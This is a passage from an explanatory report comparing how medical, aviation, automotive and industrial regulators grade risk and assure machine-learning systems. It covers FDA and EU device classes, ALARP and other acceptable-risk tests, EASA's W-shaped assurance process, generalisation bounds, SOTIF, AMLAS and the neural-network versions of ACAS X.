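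The difference between driving and informing care is small, and the manufacturer has a lot of influence over which one applies, because the grade depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose for the product. If Prenosis described its score as background information for doctors, the tool might drop to category II, even though the software would be the same and doctors might use it exactly as before.

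The categories do not create legal duties by themselves. A later IMDRF document on clinical evaluation linked the categories to evidence and recommended more independent review for the higher ones. The FDA adopted the document as guidance in 2017 and withdrew it in January 2026, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) attaches duties to its device classes, which run from I through IIa and IIb to III. Under Rule 11, software is at least Class IIa if the information it provides is used for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It is Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.

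A literal reading of Rule 11 puts the sepsis score in Class III. But under official European guidance, which uses the rule alongside the IMDRF matrix, software that drives care in a critical condition corresponds to Class IIb. (If laboratory tests supply most of a tool's important inputs, the separate EU regulation for diagnostic tests may apply instead.) For Class IIa and above, the maker has to satisfy a *notified body*, an independent organisation that checks the maker's quality system and technical documents. The regulation normally also requires a clinical investigation for Class III devices. Class IIb devices need clinical evidence too, but the maker can more easily use existing data.

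In December 2025, the European Commission proposed less strict classification rules for some software as part of a wider plan to simplify the regulation. Manufacturers had complained that Rule 11 left almost no medical software in Class I, where they can certify a product themselves.

### Where the answers differ

| Scheme | What it grades | Grade for the sepsis score | Evidence that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
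| FDA classes | Whether regulatory controls can make the device acceptably safe and effective | II, the middle of three | Accuracy tests on representative patients, user testing, a monitoring plan |
| IEC 62304 | Worst injury from a software failure, after outside safeguards | C, the highest, or A if the safeguards are good enough | For C, a checked design for every unit of code, plus tests |
| IMDRF matrix | Patient's condition and the role of the information | III, the second highest of four | None by law |
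| MDR Rule 11 | Harm that a decision based on the software could cause | III, the highest, or IIb under the official guidance | Clinical evidence and an outside audit, normally with a clinical investigation in III |

Everyone agrees that untreated sepsis can kill, but the grades differ because the schemes account for the doctor differently. Rule 11, read literally, bases the grade only on the harm a bad decision could cause, while the IMDRF lowers the grade if the software only helps the person deciding. Under IEC 62304, a company can count the doctor as a safeguard when grading the software if it can show that the safeguard is effective. The FDA's class also depends on what the agency already knows about that type of product.

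Each of these choices makes sense for its purpose, but together they make it hard to say how much rigour medicine requires when an error could be fatal. A developer who follows NIST's advice to borrow from healthcare could justify either a clinical investigation or a modest set of accuracy tests for nearly the same tool.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA's January 2025 draft deals with AI more directly, describing what manufacturers should submit for review and how they should manage a product throughout its life. The recommendations are not binding. The FDA says it will take a risk-based approach to deciding which tests a particular device needs, and it gives no separate list for each class.

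A manufacturer should start by explaining how the AI fits into a clinic's routine: who uses the output, what training they have, and how much of the work the device automates compared with current care. These details affect severity because the same error is more dangerous if the device has replaced the person who would have noticed it. The risk file should also cover the danger that users misunderstand the output or lack information they need.

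Much of the draft is about data. The FDA asks where the training and test data came from, how experts decided on the correct answers, and whether the test patients resemble the device's intended patients. It gives the example of photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, in which a ruler is visible. If rulers appear mainly in pictures of diseased skin, a model can learn to detect rulers instead of melanoma, and it will still seem accurate if the test pictures have the same flaw. The FDA therefore suggests taking test data from completely different clinical sites than the training data and keeping the test data away from the developers.

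Manufacturers should report performance with confidence intervals, which show how uncertain an estimate is, and break it down by characteristics such as sex, age, disease severity and equipment. They should also describe their cybersecurity, their plans for monitoring the device and its known limitations, and provide a public summary. (A manufacturer can also seek approval in advance for certain later changes to the model.)

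The draft is not yet final. The FDA put it on the lower-priority list in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* and did not finish it that year. On 2 October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA had made it a top priority for the next twelve months. McCarty (2025) reported in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* that two large trade associations had argued that the draft partly repeats existing guidance.

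### Do the tiers demand enough?

The FDA's public list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list goes back to 1995, and the FDA warns that it is incomplete. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that none of the devices used generative AI.

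Nearly all the AI devices the FDA has authorised reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports on a study of authorisations up to the end of 2025, which found that the FDA had cleared 1,376 of 1,430 devices (96%) through the 510(k) route. The other 54 went through the De Novo and PMA routes.

Critics object that comparing a new device with an earlier one can hide the earlier one's weaknesses. The FDA accepts that an AI device can be substantially equivalent to a device without AI, if it has the same purpose and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Small losses can also add up over several generations. Suppose a tool detects 90% of cases, and reviewers accept a successor that detects 88% as equivalent. If every later successor also loses two percentage points, the fifth successor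 detects only 80%, although each looked close to its predicate. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, concluded that the 510(k) process was not designed to establish safety and effectiveness and recommended replacing it.

Critics also point to how little clinical evidence manufacturers disclose. IntuitionLabs summarises an analysis of 691 cleared AI devices in which only 1.6% cited data from a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes. Some of the missing evidence may be in confidential files, and a radiology tool that only measures organ size may not need a randomised trial. The lack of disclosed trial and outcome data is harder to defend for a sepsis or stroke tool, whose value depends on people treating patients sooner.

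The FDA says that devices on its list have met its requirements, including "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. Special controls support this claim, because a company with a new sepsis tool must carry out the tests the FDA set for that type of device as well as citing the ImmunoScore as a precedent. The tests make a slow decline in accuracy easier to notice, but the controls set no minimum, so reviewers still have to decide when accuracy has fallen too low.

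Industry mainly argues that caution also causes deaths. If a sepsis tool works, patients die while its maker runs another trial. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The argument about deaths holds for tools that work, but it takes evidence to know which ones do. A better argument for the 510(k) is that it avoids repeating research when a new product barely differs from a proven one.

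The Congressional Research Service describes a wider disagreement over the FDA's powers. Some people think rules written for devices that stay the same are a poor fit for AI, and in 2024 Congress's audit office, the GAO, recommended that the FDA identify the legal changes it needs. Others consider the existing powers flexible enough, noting that the FDA can exempt types of Class II device from the 510(k) requirement, an option that had been under consideration for several kinds of AI radiology device.

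### Software outside the tiers

In 2016 Congress excluded certain *clinical decision support* software, which helps health professionals make decisions, from the legal definition of a device, so the device classes do not apply to it. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments. It must work with ordinary medical information and support a professional's judgement without directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

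The FDA widened the practical effect of this exclusion in January 2026. It still treats software that gives one specific answer, instead of a list of options, as a device, but it no longer intends to enforce the rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing that March, gives examples. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can go unregulated. Software that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours cannot, because a doctor has too little time to consider the reasoning.

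Software that detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is also still regulated as a device. The FDA's reason is *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. This is a sensible line, and it addresses the hazard that the ImmunoScore's labelling does little to address.

But the criteria cover how well a professional can check the software (controllability, in the car standard's terms) and leave out how badly a mistake could hurt the patient (severity). Another of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier treatment. A wrong choice could kill someone with a severe infection, yet the FDA does not intend to regulate the software if it meets the conditions. That is reasonable only if doctors actually review the software's reasoning,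 and the FDA has no specific recommendations on what user testing would show that they do.

According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute and held back useful software. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, agree that the FDA has at times been too conservative about low-risk software. But they note that the agency relaxed its policy without asking for public comment, question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety, and warn that risk scores nobody has properly validated could harm patients.

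On the same day, the FDA relaxed its policy on *general wellness* products, which are for healthy living and not for treating disease. A wristband may now estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without FDA review if, among other conditions, it is non-invasive and its maker offers it solely for wellness. It may prompt the wearer to see a professional, but it may not label a reading abnormal. This gives people cheap information about their health, but a falsely normal reading could lead someone with very high blood pressure not to see a doctor, whether or not the product is labelled as a wellness device.

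The FDA is considering a grading scheme that would again consider severity alongside the human's role, at least for generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper proposes grading devices by how independently they act and how badly someone could be hurt by relying on a wrong output, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. The approach closely resembles EASA's pair of scales and has the support of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. But the FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before such devices go on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Some failures of potentially lethal devices would then be discovered only after they had harmed patients.

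## How much risk is acceptable

A severity rating helps developers decide how hard to look for dangerous failures, but not when to stop. Some chance of killing someone remains after all the tests and redesigns, and somebody has to decide whether it is small enough. NIST leaves that decision to organisations and their regulators. Levy and Perl (2026) object in *Bounding the Black Box* that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI also do not put a number on acceptable risk.

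Older industries have several tests for this, and the same machine can pass one and fail another.

### Numerical targets

The simplest test is a numerical limit that a regulator sets in advance, such as aviation's one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set a similar limit for AI, specifying the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it covers. Engineers would then check statistically whether a model stays within the limit. The advantage is that the authority would make the value judgement about acceptable risk in public, before anyone measures the product. At present, a company often makes that judgement while assessing its own system.

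Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out some of the best-known general figures for acceptable risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public. It considers a risk below about 1 in a million "broadly acceptable".

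These limits are easy to misuse because they apply to a person's total risk from an activity, not to each hazard separately. Suppose a family lives beside a plant with 20 hazards, each of which gives each family member a 1 in 20,000 chance of death per year. Every hazard is under the public limit, but together they come to about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* is a paper on such targets by the risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues.

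A target also gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once it has met the target, even if a £5 part would halve what remains.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law gives companies that reason. They must make risks *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), a test from a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapse underground. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the judgment, in which the Court of Appeal told owners to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. Owners may stop reducing the risk only when the money, time and trouble needed are in "gross disproportion" to it.

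Suppose a carmaker could add a second sensor to a million cars at £100 each, or £100 million in total, and its engineers expect this to prevent 20 deaths. British officials value each prevented death at roughly £2 million in such calculations, so the benefit is £40 million. The sensor would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it costs 2.5 times as much as it is worth. To leave the sensor out under ALARP, the carmaker would have to argue that 2.5 times is grossly disproportionate, which would be difficult. There is no fixed ratio for gross disproportion, but HSE cites a judge's remark that cost should count for less as the risk grows.

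HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, combines this test with numerical limits. Above the upper limit, an operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. Between the limits, it must make a specific ALARP case, with more detail for greater risks. Below the lower limit, it can rely on established good practice, provided it is up to date and relevant.

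ALARP is useful for trained models because developers can almost always collect more data. It would let them stop when the cost of another month of collection would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. However, they would need to estimate that reduction in risk, and they have little established good practice to follow while aviation's own standard for machine learning is still a draft. ALARP also assumes that the system will be built, so a company can make a product as safe as is reasonably practicable and still leave people worse off than they were without it.

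### At least as safe as what it replaces

Railway engineers judge acceptable risk with a comparative test, which French engineers call *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". A new signalling system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, though it may be worse in one respect if it is better in another. EASA takes a similar position on AI, which it says "cannot lower safety expectations". A comparative test doesn't require anyone to put a price on a life, because people already live with the risk of the existing system.

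Whether an automated car counts as safe enough depends heavily on which drivers it is compared with. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose drivers as a whole have ten serious crashes per 100 million kilometres and careful drivers have five. An automated car that has eight is safer than the average, but a careful driver who switches to it is worse off. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the stricter comparison, with "careful and competent human drivers".

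The choice of what to compare an AI system with is just as important in medicine. A tool that reads X-rays slightly worse than a specialist would lower the quality of care in a large hospital but greatly improve it in a clinic with no specialist. Some AI products do something nobody did before, so there is nothing to compare them with.

### Weighing benefit against risk

Doctors accept some treatments that would seem reckless in other industries. Chemotherapy can kill, but for many patients untreated cancer is more likely to. When deciding whether to approve a Class III device, the FDA is required by US law to weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. A 1% chance of death might therefore be acceptable for a heart pump but unacceptable for a device that smooths wrinkles, even though the harm is equally severe.

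Diagnostic software helps or harms patients through the decisions that follow from its use. For example, a hospital might use a sepsis tool on 10,000 patients and save eight of them through earlier treatment. Two others might die because a low score reassured their doctors, and one might die from a reaction to antibiotics given because of a false alarm. The tool would save five lives on balance, but the three people it harmed would be different from the eight it saved.

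Chemotherapy is different because the patient who takes the risk also has the chance of a cure, and can refuse. Few patients would know that the hospital was using a sepsis tool. One could reasonably argue that every patient stands to gain when they arrive, since nobody knows yet whom the tool will help, unless the tool is systematically worse for some group. Members of that group might expect to be worse off from the start.

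Even when a device's benefits outweigh its risks, the EU's device regulation requires the maker to reduce those risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. If a simple change to the sepsis tool would prevent one of the three deaths, the maker must include it, even though the tool already saves eight lives.

### EASA's net safety benefit

Aircraft certification has traditionally not counted the safety benefits of new equipment. If a new warning system for pilots could fail dangerously, the safety assessment covers that failure but gives no credit for the crashes the system might prevent. EASA's *Net Safety Benefit* (2021) introduced a limited exception for single-engine aeroplanes and small helicopters.

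EASA found that most European helicopter accidents over ten years involved small helicopters, and that automatic stabilisation or better awareness of the surroundings would have helped. Suitable equipment existed, but proving that it met the rules often cost too much. EASA also says in a separate proposal on helicopters that strict safety objectives can keep equipment that would improve safety out of simple aircraft.

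The 2021 policy lets an applicant ask to develop such equipment one assurance level lower, for instance at DAL C instead of DAL B. For software, moving from DAL B to DAL C removes 7 of the 69 objectives and 13 of the 18 independent checks. The severity rating and the permitted probability of failure stay the same.

EASA attaches several conditions. The equipment must address a safety problem EASA has already identified in its annual review or European safety plan. It must not give the aircraft a new capability, such as flying on instruments when it could previously fly only in good visibility. Otherwise pilots might offset the safety gain by flying in worse weather. EASA will not accept DAL D where a failure could be catastrophic, and may add restrictions where it could be hazardous. A board decides each case because these assessments are, as EASA admits, "somewhat subjective".

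EASA's June 2026 draft guidance would offer similar credit for AI, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters. In this account, an AI system shown to make operations safer overall could earn a one-level reduction. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take a system below a set floor, and an EASA board would again decide.

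This credit could matter more for AI than for ordinary equipment. EASA initially accepts AI components at DAL C but not at DAL B. If it applied that limit after the reduction, a difference of one level could determine whether a project goes ahead. EASA says that some AI applications enable safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve, and keeping these out of aircraft on safety grounds would be self-defeating.

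But the idea is partly circular, because an applicant who cites the expected benefit to justify less assurance is relying in part on a result that the assurance was supposed to establish. The one-level limit keeps this problem small, and so would evidence of benefit from actual flights instead of the developer's predictions.

### The cost of waiting

The best-known argument for accepting imperfect systems sooner is about cars. Mark Rosekind, then the head of the US road safety agency, said in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before, and asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect automated cars. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, from the American policy institute RAND, describes how RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to answer his question.

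In their 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves compared a policy of allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Nobody knew how fast people would adopt the cars or how fast the cars would improve, so the researchers ran their model for 500 scenarios. The 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all of the scenarios over about 15 years and in every scenario over about 30 years, possibly by hundreds of thousands of lives (Canadian Underwriter, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*).

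As a rough calculation, suppose automated cars do a tenth of all American driving, and human drivers would have caused about 3,520 deaths a year over the same distance. Cars that are 10% safer would prevent 352 of these deaths a year, and cars that are 90% safer would prevent 3,168. Ten years of the slightly safer cars would save about 3,500 people, which is a strong reason to start using them but far fewer than hundreds of thousands. The larger totals require the cars to take over much more of the driving and to improve sooner because they are already on the road. If developers could improve them just as quickly on test tracks and in simulators, much of the advantage of early use would disappear.

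The argument also assumes that somebody can tell when a car is 10% safer than human drivers. In every scenario, the cars meet the standard each policy requires when they go on sale, but a real developer has only an estimate of how safe they are. If the cars turned out to be 10% worse than human drivers, they would kill an extra 352 people a year, and it could take a long time to notice.

Another objection is that the deaths may fall on different people. Suppose automated cars prevented 5,000 deaths among people in cars but caused 1,000 more among pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 4,000, but pedestrians would be in more danger and benefit little. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* recommends subtracting any risk that a safety measure transfers to other people from its benefits. That gives the right total, but the cars would still show a net benefit. HSE's limits on individual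 risk would protect pedestrians better, because they apply to the person in the most danger, however much everyone else gains.

People also seem to tolerate fewer deaths caused by machines than by other people. In a 2019 study by Peng Liu and colleagues, people in China wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Groves think attitudes should change. According to The Drive's *Waiting for Perfect Self-Driving Cars Will Cost Lives, Researchers Argue*, they complain that a minor bump involving a self-driving car gets more attention than fatal crashes between ordinary cars.

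People have reasons to hold automated cars to a stricter standard than human drivers, though some of the demand is probably prejudice, since being killed by a drunk driver is no better. A pedestrian never agreed to share the road with a company's software, and a mistake in that software may be in every car the company sells. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* recognises that society may want stricter control of risks that offend its sense of fairness. Public anger also has practical effects. If a terrible crash stopped automated driving for a year when the cars were 90% safer than human drivers, the lost benefit would cancel out nine years of benefit from cars that were 10% safer.

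On balance, Kalra and Groves are right that self-driving cars need not be nearly perfect before they are deployed, but their argument supports a limited release more than a general one. A small fleet puts few people at risk while its developer learns how safe the cars are. Waymo's driverless taxis started this way, and researchers can now compare their crash record with that of human drivers.

### Small risks and very large numbers

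A small fleet also does less damage for a simpler reason, which a severity rating per event leaves out. The expected number of injuries depends on how often people use a system:

expected injuries = probability of injury per use × number of uses

Suppose a phone app that advises people about their symptoms has a 1 in 1 million chance of causing a serious injury each time someone uses it. Over a billion uses, it would cause about 1,000 serious injuries. A hospital device with a 1 in 10,000 risk per use is 100 times as dangerous to each patient, but if hospitals use it 20,000 times, it would injure only about two people. A risk matrix based on the risk per use would rank the hospital device as the greater danger.

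The app may also look safe to each of its users. If 100 million people each use it ten times a year, each person's risk of injury that year is about 1 in 100,000. Even if every injury were fatal, that would be a tenth of HSE's limit for the public.

Aviation's targets make the total easier to see because they are set per flight hour and can be multiplied by the hours flown. If there are 100 possible catastrophic failures, as regulators assume, the rules allow one accident from them per 10 million flight hours. That would mean ten accidents a year at 100 million flight hours a year and 20 at 200 million, even with every aircraft meeting its target. Forecasters in the 1990s warned that growing traffic could lead to about one airliner crash a week even if the accident rate stayed level. A White House commission responded in 1997 by calling for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten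 years.

A regulator can also set a limit on total harm and work out the acceptable risk per use from that. If it would tolerate ten serious injuries a year from the symptom app, the risk per use could be 1 in 100,000 at a million uses a year, but only 1 in 100 million at a billion. The requirement becomes stricter as the product spreads, which seems right. But this rule alone would let a company expose its first customers to 1,000 times as much risk per use as its later ones, so the regulator also needs to limit individual risk.

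The unit of a failure rate also matters. A rate of one in a million sounds excellent for a model that detects pedestrians. But if the rate is per image and the camera takes 30 images a second, the model fails about once every nine hours on average. Many of these failures would be harmless, because the model gets another image a thirtieth of a second later. Others would come in long runs, because consecutive images look much alike. A rate per image does not distinguish isolated failures from long runs.

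Averages also don't show whether injuries happen together. Suppose an update to the app has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that would injure a million people in one day. The expected number of injuries is 1,000, as in the original example. Hospitals could cope with 1,000 separate injuries over a year, but not with a million at once. HSE therefore considers *societal risk*, the risk of many people coming to harm together, as well as individual risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* suggests that an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Software that runs in millions of places at once needs such a limit more than a chemical plant does.

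A limit on the total works only if someone tracks that total. An airline knows how many hours it flies, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know how many of its customers' products give medical advice. The thresholds these developers set for their most powerful models mostly concern what a model can do. If 1,000 companies each built a symptom app on the same model and shared the billion uses equally, each would see about one serious injury a year and could easily attribute it to bad luck.

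## Assurance of the trained model

Once there is a limit on risk, the developer has to show that the trained model stays within it. Nobody can trace the model's weights back to requirements as engineers do with lines of code. The SAE International and EUROCAE committee drafting aviation's machine learning standard acknowledges this gap in a presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

Developers trace requirements to the data rather than to the model's weights. For example, a camera system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft may have to work in rain. A reviewer can follow that requirement to the declared operating conditions, which include rain up to a certain intensity, and then to a rule about how many rainy images the data must contain. The reviewer can examine those images and the model's results on rainy images not used in training. This trace does not extend from the images to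 the weights, so developers also provide evidence about how they trained the model and how it behaves.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of a safety-critical system as a V. They go down the left side from requirements to detailed design, then up the right side, testing each level against the one opposite. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which turns the drawing into a W. The steps are roughly these:

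| Step | What the developer does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Turns the system's safety requirements into requirements for the part containing the model | Performance targets, an operational design domain (ODD) and data quality requirements |
| Data management | Collects, labels, cleans and divides the data | Three separate data sets, with a record of where the data came from and every change to them |
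| Preparation for learning | Chooses the type of model, the training method and the acceptable errors | A training plan and a limit on how much worse the model could do on new data |
| Training | Fits the weights and compares versions of the model | A trained model and its training records |
| Learning verification | Tests the model on unused data and under disturbance | Measured performance for the safety assessment, and a fixed description of the model |
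| Implementation | Converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer | An executable version, with checks on the effect of each conversion |
| Verification on the target hardware | Tests the converted model on that computer, connected to its sensors | Evidence about the version that will fly |
| Final review | Checks that the data and tests covered the requirements and the ODD | Confirmation that the work is complete, with an explanation of any discrepancies |

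The ODD is a list of parameters with permitted ranges, such as distance from the runway, visibility and blur from camera vibration. Some ranges depend on others, so the developer might allow heavy rain only at short distances. The ODD can be narrower than the whole system's operating conditions. If the aircraft may land in fog but the model's ODD excludes fog, something other than the model has to find the runway.

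The data quality requirements cover matters such as accuracy, resolution, labelling and whether the data represent the ODD. They also specify how independent the three data sets must be. The developer uses the *training set* to adjust the weights and the *validation set* to choose between versions of the model, and keeps the *test set* for the end. The validation and test sets must be separate because the version that scores best in validation may owe part of its score to luck. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions that are all 95% accurate and tries each on 1,000 validation images. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 97% by chance. A fresh test set would give a score close to 95%, but it can be relied on for this only once. EASA warns that a new test set may be necessary if the developer changes the model in response to the result.

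At lower assurance levels, some of these objectives become optional and the rest can be applied less strictly. For example, EASA expects strict separation of the data sets at higher levels, but it might accept some overlap between the test data and the other sets for a less critical system. That would save money when data are scarce, but it would also inflate the test score.

### From test results to new inputs

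A developer can measure a model's errors on existing images but needs to know about images the camera has yet to take. EASA therefore asks for a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how much worse the model could do in service than in development. The limit holds only with a certain probability, since the developer may have been unlucky with the data. One classic version is:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

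Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the probability that the limit fails, and d is the "VC dimension", a measure of how flexible the type of model is. A flexible model can fit accidental patterns as well as real ones, so it needs more data. With a d of 1,000, a million examples and a δ of 0.001, the gap is below about 0.09. A model that is wrong on 1% of its training examples could then be wrong nearly 10% of the time in service. Reducing the gap to 0.001 would take about 17 billion examples.

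Large neural networks are usually much more flexible than this, and EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for them unless there is an unreasonable amount of data. A large, separate test set can give a tighter bound, because the calculation then doesn't depend on the model's flexibility. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that EASA's June 2026 draft splits the objective into a limit calculated in advance and a check afterwards. This seems sensible, because the check can still be informative when the calculation is not.

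Developers must also check the model's *stability* across the whole ODD, meaning that small changes in the input, such as sensor noise, do not change the output much. (A separate objective is to check whether small changes in the training data would have produced a very different model.) They must also examine its *robustness* to adverse conditions, including snow, inputs outside the ODD and inputs designed to fool the model.

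Converting the trained model to run on the aircraft's computer can undo some of this work. Developers often remove weights or store them with fewer digits to save memory, and the model may then misclassify an image it had barely classified correctly. EASA wants changes that affect behaviour to go back through learning verification. It also says that graphics processors, the chips on which developers usually train neural networks, need new guidance before aircraft can use them, because their timing is hard to predict. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that approval does not carry over automatically if the developer later changes the hardware.

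### Measuring coverage of the ODD

A generalisation bound assumes that the data resemble what the system will meet in service, so that resemblance has to be measured. One method EASA suggests is to divide the ODD into boxes and count the examples in each. Five parameters with ten intervals each give 100,000 boxes, but ten such parameters give 10 billion, most of which will be empty.

For its final review, EASA asks for a more practical evaluation that covers every pair of parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and if each parameter is divided into ten intervals, there are 4,500 combinations to cover. This evaluation would expose a runway detector that fails in rain at dusk, but it could miss one that fails in those conditions only when the approach is also steep.

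Images also vary in ways that no list of parameters can capture, and EASA says it is impossible to codify every possible background. A European research project called MLEAP looked for other measures of completeness. One reduces the data to two or three dimensions so that experts can look for gaps. Another compares the training and test sets example by example, and a third uses entropy, a measure of variety, to find complicated regions that may have too few examples. The project found that experts have to judge completeness case by case, which takes several methods and a lot of work.

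Developers can also define the operating conditions from the data, as Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues propose in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). An operational design domain (ODD) defined this way should match the data well and so accurately describe where the evidence applies. But the aircraft may still leave those conditions, and the system then has to detect this while it is running.

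### When nothing is broken

A model can meet its performance targets inside its ODD and still be dangerous if the targets or the ODD were inadequate. Carmakers handle this kind of hazard with ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), the companion to ISO 26262. It covers designs that are inadequate because the specification left something out or because the technology has limits. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying on an assistance system to drive the car unsupervised.

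In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between labels such as "vehicle" and "bicycle", and with each switch it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, a hazard that a search for broken parts would not have revealed.

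Under ISO 21448, engineers look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that turn a weakness in the system into dangerous behaviour. They classify driving scenarios as hazardous or not, and as known or unknown. They reduce known hazards by changing the design or restricting the system's use, and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. Because they cannot tell when they have found every hazardous scenario, the standard requires developers to set a target for the remaining risk and argue that they have met it.

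### AMLAS and the link to system safety

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for making this kind of argument. It has six stages, and each adds a section to the safety case. The developer first describes the system and the model's role in it, then turns the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model. The other four stages cover data, training, verification and the model's integration into the system. The developer verifies the model with data that the people who trained it have not seen.

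AMLAS overlaps with much of the W-shaped process, but it organises the evidence as an argument. At each stage, the developer has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. For example, the developer must argue that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for the model's safety requirements. AMLAS does not specify how much evidence is enough, so two developers could follow it faithfully and do very different amounts of testing.

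Its second stage matters most for linking a model's accuracy to the safety of the whole system. Suppose a car travels at 50 kilometres an hour towards a crossing and has about two seconds to recognise a pedestrian before it must brake. At ten images a second, the model gets 20 chances, and the braking software acts after three detections in a row. If a model misses 10% of images at random, the car almost always stops, because three detections in a row soon occur. Another model misses only 0.2% of images, but they are all the images of one pedestrian in 500, and the car hits that person. The second model is far more dangerous even though it is far more accurate. A useful safety requirement would therefore limit how often the model misses a pedestrian throughout the approach.

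Borg and colleagues tried AMLAS on a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator, and published the complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK Is Safe* (2023). Although they kept the ODD minimal, they found that both AMLAS and SOTIF gave only high-level guidance, so they had to work out the details for their system themselves. Aviation developers may be in a similar position at first. The documents with supporting information and use cases have a target date of June 2027, six months after the machine learning standard itself, according to *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page for the European half of the drafting committee.

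### Collision avoidance with a complete specification

Engineers can assure a trained model much more thoroughly when they already have the right answer for every situation. The best-studied example is ACAS X, the planned successor to the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gives vertical instructions, and ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, also gives turn instructions.

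To design ACAS X, engineers described an encounter between two aircraft as a series of short steps. At each step the system chooses an instruction, called an advisory, and the aircraft then move in a partly unpredictable way. The engineers gave a near collision a large penalty and an unnecessary alert a small one. A computer then worked backwards through the possible encounters to produce a table of scores for each advisory in each situation. In flight, the system looks up the current situation in the table and issues the advisory with the highest score.

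The table is too large for an aircraft's computer. Christensen and colleagues put the raw version at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned the horizontal table for ACAS Xu by a factor of about 180, it exceeded 2 gigabytes and needed at least 4 gigabytes of memory to run. A recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes.

Since 2016, researchers have therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. A network stores weights and uses them to calculate approximate scores, instead of storing every entry. For an early version of ACAS Xu, 45 small networks took up less than 3 megabytes. But the approximate scores will sometimes rank the wrong advisory first, which in the worst case could turn one aircraft towards the other.

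#### What Reluplex could prove

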